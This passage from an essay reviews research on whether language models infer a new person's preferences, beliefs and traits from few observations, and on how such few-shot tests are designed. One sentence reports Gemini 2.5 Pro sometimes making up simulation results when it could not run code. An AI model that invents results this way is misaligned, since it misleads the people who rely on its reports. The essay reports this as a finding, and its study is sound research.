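The ghost example also shows that experience of films isn't quite the same as experience of people. The rater used a convention of horror films, which reflects how screenwriters construct a plot much more than what Epps is like. A machine could learn many such conventions from 807 scripts and improve at ToM-in-AMC without getting any better at understanding a new colleague.

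### Newer models

The 20-point gap was measured on GPT models from 2023, which are now several generations old. Yu and colleagues have made the code and data public, but there appears to be no published rerun of ToM-in-AMC on a model from 2025 or 2026. Their project page presents only the original results.

Several of the same researchers later built CharToM-QA, the test based on classic novels, and tried newer models on it. People who had not read the novel did only about as well as GPT-4o on that test, whereas the raters in the film study, who also started as newcomers, easily beat GPT-4. The two studies used different questions and models, but one obvious difference is that the film raters had read everything up to the scene in question. *MovieGraph-ToM*, by Wei, Ni and colleagues, has since introduced another film-based test of theory of mind, but its task is different, so its scores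 can't show whether newer models have caught up with the two raters.

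## Do language models learn about a person as evidence comes in?

GPT-4 had 10 or 20 film scenes in its input when it guessed who was speaking, and its final score doesn't show how its picture of each character developed. Other researchers have tracked language models round by round as evidence about one user or opponent builds up, and compared them with an observer who updates correctly.

### How a prompt can work like a training set

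A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text and adjusting its weights after each mistake. The texts are by and about many different people. A letter writer's tone and a fictional character's habits tend to carry through a text, so the first half helps to predict the second. A model that infers from the opening page that the narrator exaggerates will predict the later pages better. Training therefore favours weights that make good use of the earlier text.

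In the meta-learning scheme, each text is a task, the weights are the shared knowledge φ, and the text so far is the small training set Sᵢ. When a later prompt describes five things a stranger did, φ stays fixed and the prompt provides the observations. The match isn't perfect, because nobody divided the texts into tasks or trained the model explicitly to learn faster. But the result can be similar, with a prior that comes from text by many people and evidence about one person in the prompt.

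*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a prompt that pairs "the sea" with "la mer" and "the window" with "la fenêtre", then ends with "cheese", which the model should translate as "fromage". A few pairs like these can show the task to a model that has already learned French, but they can't teach the language.

In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues gave this idea a Bayesian form. They treated a prompt as the start of a document that some hidden concept k has produced, and in-context learning as working out which concept it is:

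P(next words | prompt) = Σₖ P(next words | k, prompt) × P(k | prompt)

This is the formula from the letters example, with a concept in place of a trait. If the text is about one person, k could be the kind of person they are.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) lists several findings that count against this account. Language models may answer differently when the same examples come in a different order, and the weight they give an example depends on its position. According to one study the paper cites, models are Bayesian only on average across possible orders. Suppose a man returns a lost wallet on Monday and keeps one on Tuesday. An observer who thinks honesty is a fixed trait should judge him the same way if he had done these things in the reverse order. But order sometimes carries information about a person, as it did for the man who gave up sugar in his coffee,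 and an order effect is a mistake only when the order carries none.

The Bayesian account also leaves open whether the prior is accurate, since a model could follow Bayes' rule exactly but start with badly wrong assumptions about people. To distinguish poor updating from a poor prior, researchers need a task in which they know the best possible prediction after every observation.

### Choosing flights for a stranger

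In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) had language models act as booking assistants for simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights, recommended one, and was told which one the user preferred. After each round, the researchers also tested it on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers.

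Each user scored a flight like this and chose the one with the highest score:

score = w₁ × departure time + w₂ × duration + w₃ × stops + w₄ × price

Each weight was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so a user with −1 for price strongly preferred cheap flights. There are 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who has no preferences.

The standard of comparison was the Bayesian Assistant, a program that initially assigns equal probability to all 624 users. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently, and it bases its next recommendation on the average weights of those who remain. Suppose a user chooses a ten-hour flight with two stops for $100 over a four-hour direct flight for $750. She may want to save money, but the choice doesn't rule out those of the 624 users who enjoy long journeys and changing planes. A later choice between two flights that differ only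 in price would be more informative.

The table shows how often each assistant picked the user's preferred flight. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

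Most of the models learned much less from four further rounds than the Bayesian Assistant did. Llama 3 70B was an exception, gaining 13 points compared with eight for people. The human score comes from 720 participants, who advised 48 of the simulated users.

Qiu and colleagues tried several ways of helping Gemma 2 9B. They asked it to reason step by step, gave it plain numbers instead of descriptions, and let it continue for 30 rounds, but its recommendations were never right more than 39% of the time.

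The simulated users were also unusual, since as many of them preferred expensive flights as cheap ones. An assistant with ordinary expectations of travellers therefore started with the wrong prior, which may have held back the human participants too. In another experiment, where 500 real people chose the flights, the original models did well after seeing a single choice but still didn't improve with more. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to common preferences, such as wanting a cheap ticket. The models therefore learned little about the person they were advising, although their general expectations of travellers were useful.

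The models also failed to use some of what they had learned. When researchers asked Gemma to rate a user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5 and calculated the best flight from those ratings, they got the right answer 48% of the time, compared with 37% for Gemma's own recommendations. Even when they told Gemma what the Bayesian Assistant had concluded about the user's preferences, its recommendations were right only 38% of the time.

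### Learning from good guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models, including Gemma 2 9B, on ten conversations with each of the 624 users. In one version, the assistant always recommended the right flight. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, the assistant gave the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows Gemma's accuracy in the final round, on flights and on two tasks it had not trained on.

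| Gemma's training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Right answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |

The two other models, from the Llama and Qwen families, showed the same order on all three tasks.

A model learns more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses than from right answers because each guess depends only on the evidence so far, and the model can learn how the two are related. In the first round, nobody could know which flight a new user will prefer, so training on the right answer teaches a model to copy a choice it can't predict from the evidence.

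Bayesian teaching is meta-learning in the strict sense, because each user is a task and the training aims to make the model better at learning about users. The flight test doesn't show how well this works for new kinds of user, since all 624 combinations of weights had appeared in training. The shopping task is better evidence because it used real products and gave users goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt, so the models must have learned something more general than the set of possible travellers. Training directly on shopping conversations worked even better.

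The trained models also improved from round to round when real people chose the flights. Those trained on Bayesian guesses beat the Bayesian Assistant, which assumes that people never choose against their preferences and so may rule out the right answer after one careless choice. Every assistant did worse with real people than with simulated ones, because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences.

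Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, examined what the training had changed inside Gemma. They used probes, simple models for reading particular information from a network's internal activity, to look for the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences. They found it in the middle layers of both trained versions, more clearly in the one that had learned from Bayesian guesses, and hardly at all in the original. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change either trained version's accuracy, so neither had the order problem that critics of the Bayesian account describe.

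The version that had learned from right answers also contained more information about the user than it used. When the researchers replaced its internal beliefs with those of the Bayesian-taught version, its recommendations became more like the Bayesian Assistant's, but still matched them less closely than the Bayesian-taught version's did. Bayesian teaching apparently improved both the model's beliefs about the user and its ability to act on them.

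### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish predicting what others will do ("literal theory of mind") from responding well to it ("functional theory of mind"). Most tests of language models measure only the literal kind. Riemer and colleagues think this is enough when testing people, because we can assume that a person who expects something will act accordingly, but they argue that we can't assume this of a language model.

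They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is how much a player loses by not playing as well as possible against a particular partner:

regret per round = (1/T) × Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here T is the number of rounds, rₜ is what the player earned in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best possible play would have earned.

In the simplest experiment, a language model played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, always playing paper gives a regret of 0, and choosing at random gives an average regret of 1. The researchers also asked the model, in separate prompts, to predict the opponent's next move.

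| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |

Mixtral predicted nearly every move, yet scored over half a point less per round than the best play would have. The basic version of Llama 2 predicted just as well but played little better than at random. Random play is the safest choice against an unknown opponent who might be clever, but it makes no sense against one who has played rock for 50 rounds.

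These are open models from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The experiment also requires very little theory of mind, because an opponent that always plays rock has no beliefs to infer. It does clearly show that a model can make a prediction and then not use it.

One remedy is to have the model predict before it moves. Sohail and colleagues tried this in a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The model played the employee, and a program that adapted to its choices played the employer. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8 points, which is about what people earned. DeepSeek's rose from 18.0 to 25.1, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 14.2 to 22.4.

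However, only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. Predicting first must have helped DeepSeek and Gemini in some other way, perhaps by making them vary their choices more, since groups that switched more often tended to earn more. So a higher payoff doesn't by itself show that a model understands its opponent better.

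GPT-5 played this game as well as people did without being told to predict first, and it did better than people at rock, paper, scissors against opponents that also adapted. Mixtral's failure to respond to an opponent is therefore not common to all language models.

### Longer games and better information

A model that starts well may still learn less and less as a game goes on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied this in three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one of its games, the opponent is one of two types with different habits. For example, if type 1 plays move A 80% of the time and type 2 plays it 40% of the time, each A should double the odds that the opponent is type 1 (0.8 / 0.4 = 2), whether it comes in round 2 or round 20.

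Using probes, Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. Across the models, the correlation between actual and correct belief changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. The opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from Llama's internal activity, and those in the middle were the hardest. An observer with this weakness might think too well of a colleague who was helpful on the first day, selfish for a month, and helpful again yesterday.

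These models also did not make full use of their beliefs. In about 95% of games, they would have earned more by choosing the best reply to the beliefs that the probes found. The internal activity of the newer GPT-5.4 mini is not public, so the researchers compared its play with the beliefs it stated. It mostly acted on those beliefs when there were two possible moves, but the gap between beliefs and play reappeared when there were three. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It describes a language model's choices well with a simple account in which they depend on one hidden number, the strength of the model's belief that something is true.

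In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues reported much better updating. In their main task, a model had to identify an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt included a prior for each of eight proteins and enough information to work out how likely each result was for each protein. Without step-by-step reasoning, models soon strayed far from the correct probabilities. When they reasoned step by step, the newer open models came close to the exact answer after every experiment, and the best of them, Gemma 4 31B, identified proteins as well as a Bayesian program did.

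In a harder version, no simple formula gave the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but when it could not run one, it sometimes made up the results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and again came close to the correct probabilities.

Opponents with beliefs of their own are harder. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested GPT-5.4 on a hide-and-seek game with two hiding places. The opponents were programs that kept a prediction of the other player's moves, so the researchers knew their beliefs exactly.

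When GPT-5.4 had an opponent's rules, it calculated the probability of the next move almost exactly in 52 of 54 cases. When it had only the history of the game, its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than answering 50% every time. In another test, it chose the better hiding place in 67% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and in 96% when the researchers gave it the true belief.

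Xie and colleagues conclude that using information about an opponent's beliefs is easier than inferring those beliefs. The test is small, with 54 decisions from six matches. Providing the opponent's true belief also reveals much of the answer, because a hider who expects you to look on the left will hide on the right. But the conclusion fits GPT-5.4's poor estimates from history alone.

The researchers also trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast the programs' moves. It forecast well when given the opponent's type and settings, but its error more than quadrupled without them. Further training with this information missing from half the examples reduced the error by about a third, although forecasts for the simplest type of opponent got worse. ToMCAT, the kitchen agent, had similar trouble without past episodes of its partner.

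These results are consistent if we consider how much of Bayes' rule each task supplied. Filbry and colleagues supplied the possible proteins, the priors and the means to work out how likely each result was, so the models only had to do the calculation, which reasoning let them write out. Sobotka and colleagues made their models choose a move by answering with a single letter, so the models couldn't write out a calculation. GPT-5.4 could reason, but it was given only the history and had to work out for itself how the opponent formed its expectations.

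So recent models seem to have less trouble with the calculation than with knowing what the evidence means. This explanation is tentative, because the studies used different models and tasks, and nobody has varied these factors within one experiment. Stronger models have also come out since GPT-5.4, the newest one in these games. When a model is learning about a person, no prompt can supply a complete list of possible characters or the probability that each would do what that person just did.

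### Learning what a user wants

Simulated opponents and flight customers are also simpler than people. *BayesBench* (2026) tests how well models infer hidden features of a simulated user or environment from a conversation. It acknowledges that real users may not fall into a few stable types, and that their goals and preferences may change as they talk.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can learn preferences that depend on the situation. One of its simulated users is a researcher who wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen and computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. The model reads eight earlier conversations in which the user reveals their preferences by complaining about the answers. Given a new request, it then has to infer what the user will want.

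None of the ten models did well. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, captured 65% of what users wanted, but only 49% of what it inferred was correct. Its combined score was 56 out of 100, which rose to 76 when it saw only the conversations that showed the relevant preference. The other models improved by 18 to 30 points. Much of the difficulty was therefore finding the right conversations in the user's history.

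Kim and colleagues looked at 50 poor answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 used a preference from the wrong situation in 86% of its answers. Llama 3.1 405B did this in 40%, and in half it ignored what the user had said before and relied on the request itself or on common sense.

Surprisingly, most models did best when the user's preference had changed over time. Kim and colleagues found that models give more weight to the latest conversations, which is where the new preference appeared. The same bias would cause errors if the latest conversation were about something else, so these results don't necessarily show that models update well.

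The test shows how well models interpret evidence about a user, but not whether they have good expectations of people in general, because the researchers deliberately chose preferences that nobody could guess from general knowledge. The conversations were artificial, with language models writing both sides. The ten models tested all date from early 2025 or before.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which includes a newer model, tests whether models can judge how well an answer suits a particular user. Gemini 3 Flash did best but stayed below 76% in every subject area. Models with no information about the user still did better than chance, because individual preferences overlap with what most people like. As with real people choosing flights, some of the accuracy came from knowledge of people in general.

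### Personality from interviews and questionnaires

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested how well models judge real people's traits, using interviews in which American adults talked about recent events in their lives. They compared the models' ratings with personality questionnaires that 518 of these people had completed in the same session.

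The ratings were quite stable when the researchers repeated the test, but they correlated only weakly with the questionnaires. The highest correlation was .27, for GPT-4.1 Mini's judgments of whether people tend to be lazy. By the conversion used for human judges, a judge with that correlation would rank two people correctly about 59% of the time. For the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure, no correlation was above .25, and asking the models to reason step by step did not help.

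The researchers also varied how much of the interview GPT-4o mini could read. With 100 tokens, most correlations were below .06. With 1,000 tokens, they reached about .22 for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and they were no higher with the full interview. This rough learning curve flattens early, as it did for people who watched longer clips of the same kind of behaviour.

The models may not be the only reason the correlations are low. The questionnaire had only ten questions, so its scores are a rough measure of personality, and people don't always describe themselves accurately. An interview about a stressful month may also contain little evidence of whether somebody has an active imagination. Human judges' ratings of the same interviews would show how much evidence of personality the interviews contain.

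In November 2026, Ye, Huo and colleagues reported somewhat better results for frontier language models in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. Across five datasets, the models' average correlations with people's own reports were between .32 and .35, while the researchers' own model, Chiron, reached .39. The difference is small, equivalent to ranking two people correctly about 63% of the time instead of about 60%. Chiron's ratings also depended less on the order of the evidence and understated the differences between people less.

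Chiron is a language model further trained on records of many individuals, so it comes close to a direct test of whether experience with many people helps with a new one. It learned to predict behaviour from about 192,000 records. In a typical example, it saw some of a person's answers to a survey about family and work and had to predict their answer to a question about cheating on taxes.

Chiron averaged 50% accuracy on people it had not trained on, compared with 39% to 42% for the frontier models. It also kept an advantage on types of data that were not in its prediction training. This is good evidence that a general language model's prior about people can be improved, at least for this kind of question.

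The behaviour in this test was mostly questionnaire answers, though, and the types of data left out of the prediction training were questionnaires too. Chiron may have learned which answers are common and how people use a five-point scale, which would help it predict anyone's answers. To see how much it learns about the individual, we would need to compare its accuracy after it has seen none, a few and many of that person's answers.

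## What should a few-shot test control for, and what would passing show?

Chiron's accuracy on new people depends on both what it already knew about people in general and what it learned about each person. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly argued in 2019 that a score on a task measures skill, which can come from knowledge a designer built in or from extensive practice, as well as from learning quickly. A program that has played millions of games of chess may beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires a new skill, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had.

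He also made a set of puzzles for this purpose, and it has grown into a series of tests. In the latest, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The games contain no words, familiar objects or conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge of the world gives little advantage.

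In March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The designers had expected even a machine that solved the games to need many more actions than a person.

Adapting to unfamiliar games doesn't show that the same models understand strangers. The games follow fixed rules and let the player experiment, whereas people are less regular, and we often have to judge them from whatever they happen to do. But models have improved so quickly at these games that we shouldn't assume they still fail at learning about unfamiliar people. For example, we may be able to infer little about GPT-5.4's successors from its poor guesses about its opponents' beliefs in hide-and-seek.

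### Reading a learning curve

The scores in this table are invented. Two systems predict which of four actions a new person will take, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Observations of each person | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 70% | 50% |
| 50 | 75% | 90% |

A would score 20 points higher than B on a test that gave five observations of each person, but 15 points lower on one that gave 50. Both results would be correct. A would be more useful at a hotel reception, where most guests stay a night or two, and B would be better at helping the same person for years.

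Which system is better depends on how many of a new person's acts it has to predict, so reducing each curve to a single number can't settle the question. Suppose each system predicts every act in turn, and its accuracy changes steadily between the measured points and stays level after 50 acts. A will have more correct predictions in total until about the 66th act, when B overtakes it.

The test needs a row with no observations, even though the systems have nothing to learn from there, because it measures how well each system predicts from its prior, meaning what it already expects of people in general. Without that row, someone who saw A's 70% after five observations might think it had learned 45 points' worth about each person, when 15 of those points came from the prior. The rest of the curve also depends on the prior. An observer who knows what people do on average will score well with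 no observations, but to improve quickly it also needs to know how people differ and which acts reveal the differences. A gains 20 points from its first observation, compared with only five for B.

### Somebody else's history

A steep curve can still be misleading, because a system may learn something from the observations other than what the person is like. A third system, C, might score 70% after five observations of each person, and 66% when the testers secretly replace them with five observations of somebody else. C could therefore get nearly all of its score without knowing anything about the individual.

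Suppose C scores 50% with no observations. Then a stranger's history raises its score by 16 points, and the right person's history adds only four more. The 16 points must come from things that are true of most people in the test, for example that they are students, or that they rarely choose the ends of a five-point scale. Those things are useful to know, but if we reported only the rise from 50% to 70%, we would credit C with understanding individuals.

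A system that uses the history as evidence about the person should predict less accurately when that history is swapped for someone else's. In the earlier example of letters, prompt people answer the same day 90% of the time and slow people 20%. An ideal observer predicting whether a woman's next reply will come the same day would be right 55% of the time before seeing any of her replies and 75% after seeing one. If the observer sees someone else's reply and believes it is hers, accuracy falls to 50.5%, which is worse than having seen nothing. The same happened to ToMnet when Rabinowitz and colleagues swapped its character embeddings.

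A small drop may also mean that the people in the test are too similar. If everyone would look for the ball in the basket, swapping one person's history for another's won't lower the score. Riemer and colleagues propose a measure that can reveal this before anyone tests a machine. It calculates how much a player loses by using the best strategy for one partner against a different partner. In rock, paper, scissors against opponents who never change their move, a player prepared for rock will play paper, which beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors. Compared with winning every time, this falls short by 0, 1 or 2 points, an average of 1 point per round. For the standard false-belief story, the loss would be close to zero.

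Testers also need a lot of data to detect a difference as small as C's. With 500 separate predictions in each condition, the margin of error on the difference between 70% and 66% is about six points either way, so C may have learned nothing about individuals. The true margin is probably wider, because predictions about the same person tend to be right or wrong together. Adding people therefore helps more than asking more questions about each one.

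### The best score the evidence permits

A score of 70% could be poor or excellent, depending on how predictable the people are. For the letters, we can calculate the best accuracy any observer could reach.

| Replies seen | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 83% |
| Any number | 85% |

Even someone who had corresponded with these people for decades could not score above 85%, because both prompt and slow people sometimes break their habits. A machine that scores 75% after one reply has learned all it can from that reply, but 75% after five replies is mediocre. If a machine scored 95% on a large test, we should suspect that it had information the testers didn't mean to give it.

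Riemer and colleagues point out that we can judge a machine's theory of mind only relative to the information it was given. If a man's actions don't reveal how he feels, the machine should be uncertain, and a test should not penalise it for that.

Researchers can calculate this limit only for simulated people, such as the flight customers, who are simpler than real people. For real people, they could estimate it roughly by asking the same questions again a few weeks later. If people repeat their own answers only 80% of the time, a machine that predicts 75% of them is probably close to the limit. TVShowGuess took another approach, in which a viewer who had seen every episode judged which lines nobody could have identified from the scripts.

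### New people and equal evidence

The people in the test should not appear in the machine's training data. This is hard to ensure with published characters, even when researchers change the names, as GPT-4's knowledge of famous films showed. It would be safer to use people whose behaviour researchers recorded after the model's training ended and never put online.

A machine may also have trained on material that closely resembles the test. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from the earlier ARC puzzles, in which each number stands for a colour. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention the colours or name the test. The paper infers that the puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. It also describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning,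 millions of times over. The test puzzles would then be new to the model, but not very different from those it had trained on. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, raise a similar concern about false-belief stories.

This problem is harder to solve for people than for puzzles, because practice on similar puzzles defeats the purpose of a puzzle test, while a few-shot test should reward experience of many people. The test therefore has to distinguish experience of people from experience of its own way of generating them. If a program generates every simulated traveller from the same 624 combinations of preferences, a machine that has practised with the program may have learned a lot about simulated travellers but very little about real ones.

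*ARC-AGI-3* recommends making the private test differ in kind from any public examples. For a test about people, that could mean recruiting participants from another country or observing them in other situations. Testers could report scores for familiar and unfamiliar populations, since the difference would show how widely the machine's expectations of people apply.

Comparisons between humans and machines must also give both equal evidence, and small technical choices can make it unequal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a setup that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% on the same games when the setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores therefore depend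 on the setup as well as the model. The highest score in ARC Prize's *Results* is GPT-6.2's 100%, but Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that it came from a special setup, so it is not comparable with scores from the standard one.

In another setup, GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs, and it built a maze solver for one game. The human players had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. In a few-shot test, people and machines should see the same observations, and if the machine can look back at them, the people should be able to as well. The film test did not meet the first condition because its human raters had read far more of each script than GPT-4 had.

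The choice of human participants also matters. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed that level. This excludes anyone who gave up, which makes the baseline harder to beat. The film test had two raters. No test can equalize the prior experience of people and machines, but it can at least describe that experience.

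### Unusual people and changed minds

A system can do well on average by predicting that everyone will act as most people do. Suppose nine diners in ten always tip and the tenth never does. A system that predicts a tip from everyone will be right 90% of the time but wrong about every exception. Learning about individuals can raise its overall score by at most ten percentage points, so testers should report the score for exceptions separately.

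Cuzzolin thinks theory of mind is most useful for predicting rare cases, but he asks how it can help with them if it is built from observations. The green marble example suggests part of an answer. An observer who knows that people's tastes in food are fairly stable can learn from a single meal that someone likes a food nobody else does.

Testers should select unusual people using different acts from the ones the machine is scored on predicting. If they use the same acts for both, many of the people selected will be ordinary people who happened to do something odd, which no observer could have predicted.

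A test should also include evidence that contradicts a first impression. In the letters example, one quick reply makes it 82% likely that the correspondent is prompt. If her second reply is late, the probability should fall to 36%. But if she has already answered quickly five times, the probability should stay above 99% after one late reply. A test needs both kinds of cases, because a machine that always follows the latest evidence would handle the first well and the second badly. Several models in CUPID seemed to have this bias toward recent evidence.

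Some facts change the meaning of earlier ones. For example, learning that houses were on fire changes how we judge a man who broke into them. Testers could give a machine the same facts in both orders. Its final opinion of the man should be the same whether it learns about the fire first or last.

A machine that did well under all these conditions would be able to use its knowledge of people in general to learn about a new person from a few observations. This conclusion would apply only to people and situations similar to those in the test, and only to the task tested, which is usually prediction.

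### Does good prediction require a theory of mind?

Imagine a man who takes an umbrella to work whenever he believes it will rain. As long as he hears the forecast every morning, a machine could use the forecast to predict correctly every time whether he will take the umbrella, without representing his beliefs.

Riemer and colleagues accept that a system can predict perfectly in this way, by relying on something that always accompanies a mental state. They don't think this matters, because they think we should define an ability by the problem it solves, not the method it uses. They argue that requiring an explicit model of other minds would make sense only if some behaviour were impossible without one. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, methods with and without an explicit model can in principle produce the same behaviour. But even if a system without such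 a model could behave correctly, training may not produce one that does, which weakens the argument.

Rabinowitz and colleagues, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, also judge understanding by how much a model of somebody helps with tasks such as prediction and planning. People understand each other while knowing almost nothing about each other's neurons, so understanding can't require an accurate picture of the mechanism.

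Dennett himself thinks beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour, which we can find by treating somebody as a rational agent. On his view, successful prediction does not always show understanding. In one of his examples, Martians predict everything people do by calculating the physics of their bodies, but he says they would still miss something real because they would not see these patterns.

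Others, such as Rocca and colleagues, define theory of mind as predicting and explaining behaviour by attributing mental states. Cuzzolin likewise requires a machine to explain why people act as they do, and contrasts this with systems that forecast where a pedestrian will walk but can't give a reason.

Asking for an explanation is not enough, though, because a language model can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. A model's predictions can also be inconsistent with its actions. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 at rock, paper, scissors against opponents who never changed their move. It lost slightly fewer points than a simple counting program, but when the researchers asked it to predict the opponent's moves, it was right only 64% of the time.

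A test is more informative when it includes situations in which a belief and the cue that usually accompanies it do not occur together. For example, a man who usually takes an umbrella when rain is forecast might miss the forecast one morning. A machine that relies on the forecast will predict that he takes the umbrella, while one that tracks his beliefs will be less certain.

Rocca and colleagues built a game on this principle. Two copies of a language model each receive a profession and a list of four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. For example, one might be a baker and the other a carpenter, and the words might be "oven", "saw", "table" and "year".

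| What the players know | Expected choice |
|---|---|
| Both know each other's profession | "Table", which has something to do with both |
| Only the baker knows the other's profession | "Saw", because the carpenter can't take baking into account |
| Neither knows the other's profession | "Year", which favours neither |

In every case, both players know who knows what. When both professions are known, a model can succeed by association alone, without considering what its partner knows. The other two cases are meant to rule that out. Most of the 14 models made the expected choice in only about 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more, and did even worse when neither knew anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always succeeded in the first two cases, but struggled with the third unless prompted to think about the other player's identity and knowledge.

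The study covered only ten sets of professions and words, and its expected choices rest on the researchers' view of what is rational. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and graded the models' reasoning, which may have helped it. But comparing the cases is useful because the words stay the same and the expected choice changes only with what each player knows.

If a machine kept passing tests like this in unfamiliar situations, it would matter less in practice whether we said it represents beliefs. The question would still matter for predicting where the machine will fail, and researchers can look for evidence in its internal activity as well as its answers.

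### Could it just be stereotyping?

System A gets 40% right before it has seen anything about the person, possibly by applying stereotypes. We can't tell from the score, because accurate expectations and stereotypes both come from knowledge of other people, and even a crude stereotype can be right more often than a random guess.

Testers could compare people who belong to the same groups, as researchers did with the faces of American candidates. For example, they could pair people of the same age, sex, nationality and occupation who have behaved differently, and ask the machine which of the two will later do a particular thing. A machine that relied only on knowledge of those groups would get about half the pairs right.

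The opposite check keeps the behaviour the same and changes the group. A machine might read that a customer has repeatedly handed back extra change, where the customer comes from one town in half the cases and another town in the rest. Its first predictions may reasonably differ if people in the two towns do behave differently, but the difference should shrink as the honest acts accumulate. If it hardly shrinks, the machine has the same fault as the shopkeeper who was too sure about his customers.

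A machine that passed both checks could revise its opinion of an individual, though acting on its first guess might still be unfair.

### Simulation and inborn knowledge

Learning from many people may be only part of how humans understand a new one. Cuzzolin describes three main theories of how people do it:

- **Theory-theory** holds that children form theories about minds and test them against experience, much as scientists do.
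- **Simulation theory** holds that we predict others by asking what we would do ourselves if we had their beliefs and desires.
- **Modular theories** hold that the brain has a specialised mechanism for the purpose, possibly a product of evolution. This would explain why theory of mind seems to develop in much the same way in different cultures.

Meta-learning is closest to theory-theory. Cuzzolin objects that storing many theories about other people would be wasteful, but meta-learning mostly avoids this because the observer keeps one general picture of people and a few adjustments for each individual.

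Simulation can't replace learning about the individual, since it has to start from that person's beliefs and desires. To imagine how a neighbour will react to a dog, we first have to know that he is afraid of dogs, perhaps because we once saw him cross the road to avoid one. In inverse planning, we could use simulation to work out what somebody with given beliefs and desires would do, and experience of other people to judge which beliefs and desires are likely. People may well use both.

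If people mostly simulate, they should be best at judging those who resemble themselves, whereas if they mostly learn from others, they should be best at judging those who resemble people they have known. These groups usually overlap, so a good test would use someone for whom they differ, such as a 25-year-old nurse who has spent years caring for people in their eighties. Simulation alone would make her better at predicting a stranger her own age, while experience might make her just as good with an 80-year-old.

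Cuzzolin's advice to use oneself as the first model of a stranger is riskier for a machine than for a person, because a language model has never been hungry or embarrassed and knows about these things only from what people have written. In the word game, when neither player knew the other's profession, failures were overwhelmingly due to at least one of them choosing a word that suited its own. Simulation should have been unusually easy there, because the partner was a copy of the same model. Each player only had to allow for its partner not knowing its profession and possibly having a different one.

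If evolution has given infants expectations about goals and effort, human learning curves partly reflect a prior that no individual had to learn. A few-shot test remains valid because it measures how well an observer's prior works, not where the prior came from. But a machine whose learning curve matched the human one might have learned about people in a different way.

### Knowing somebody for a long time

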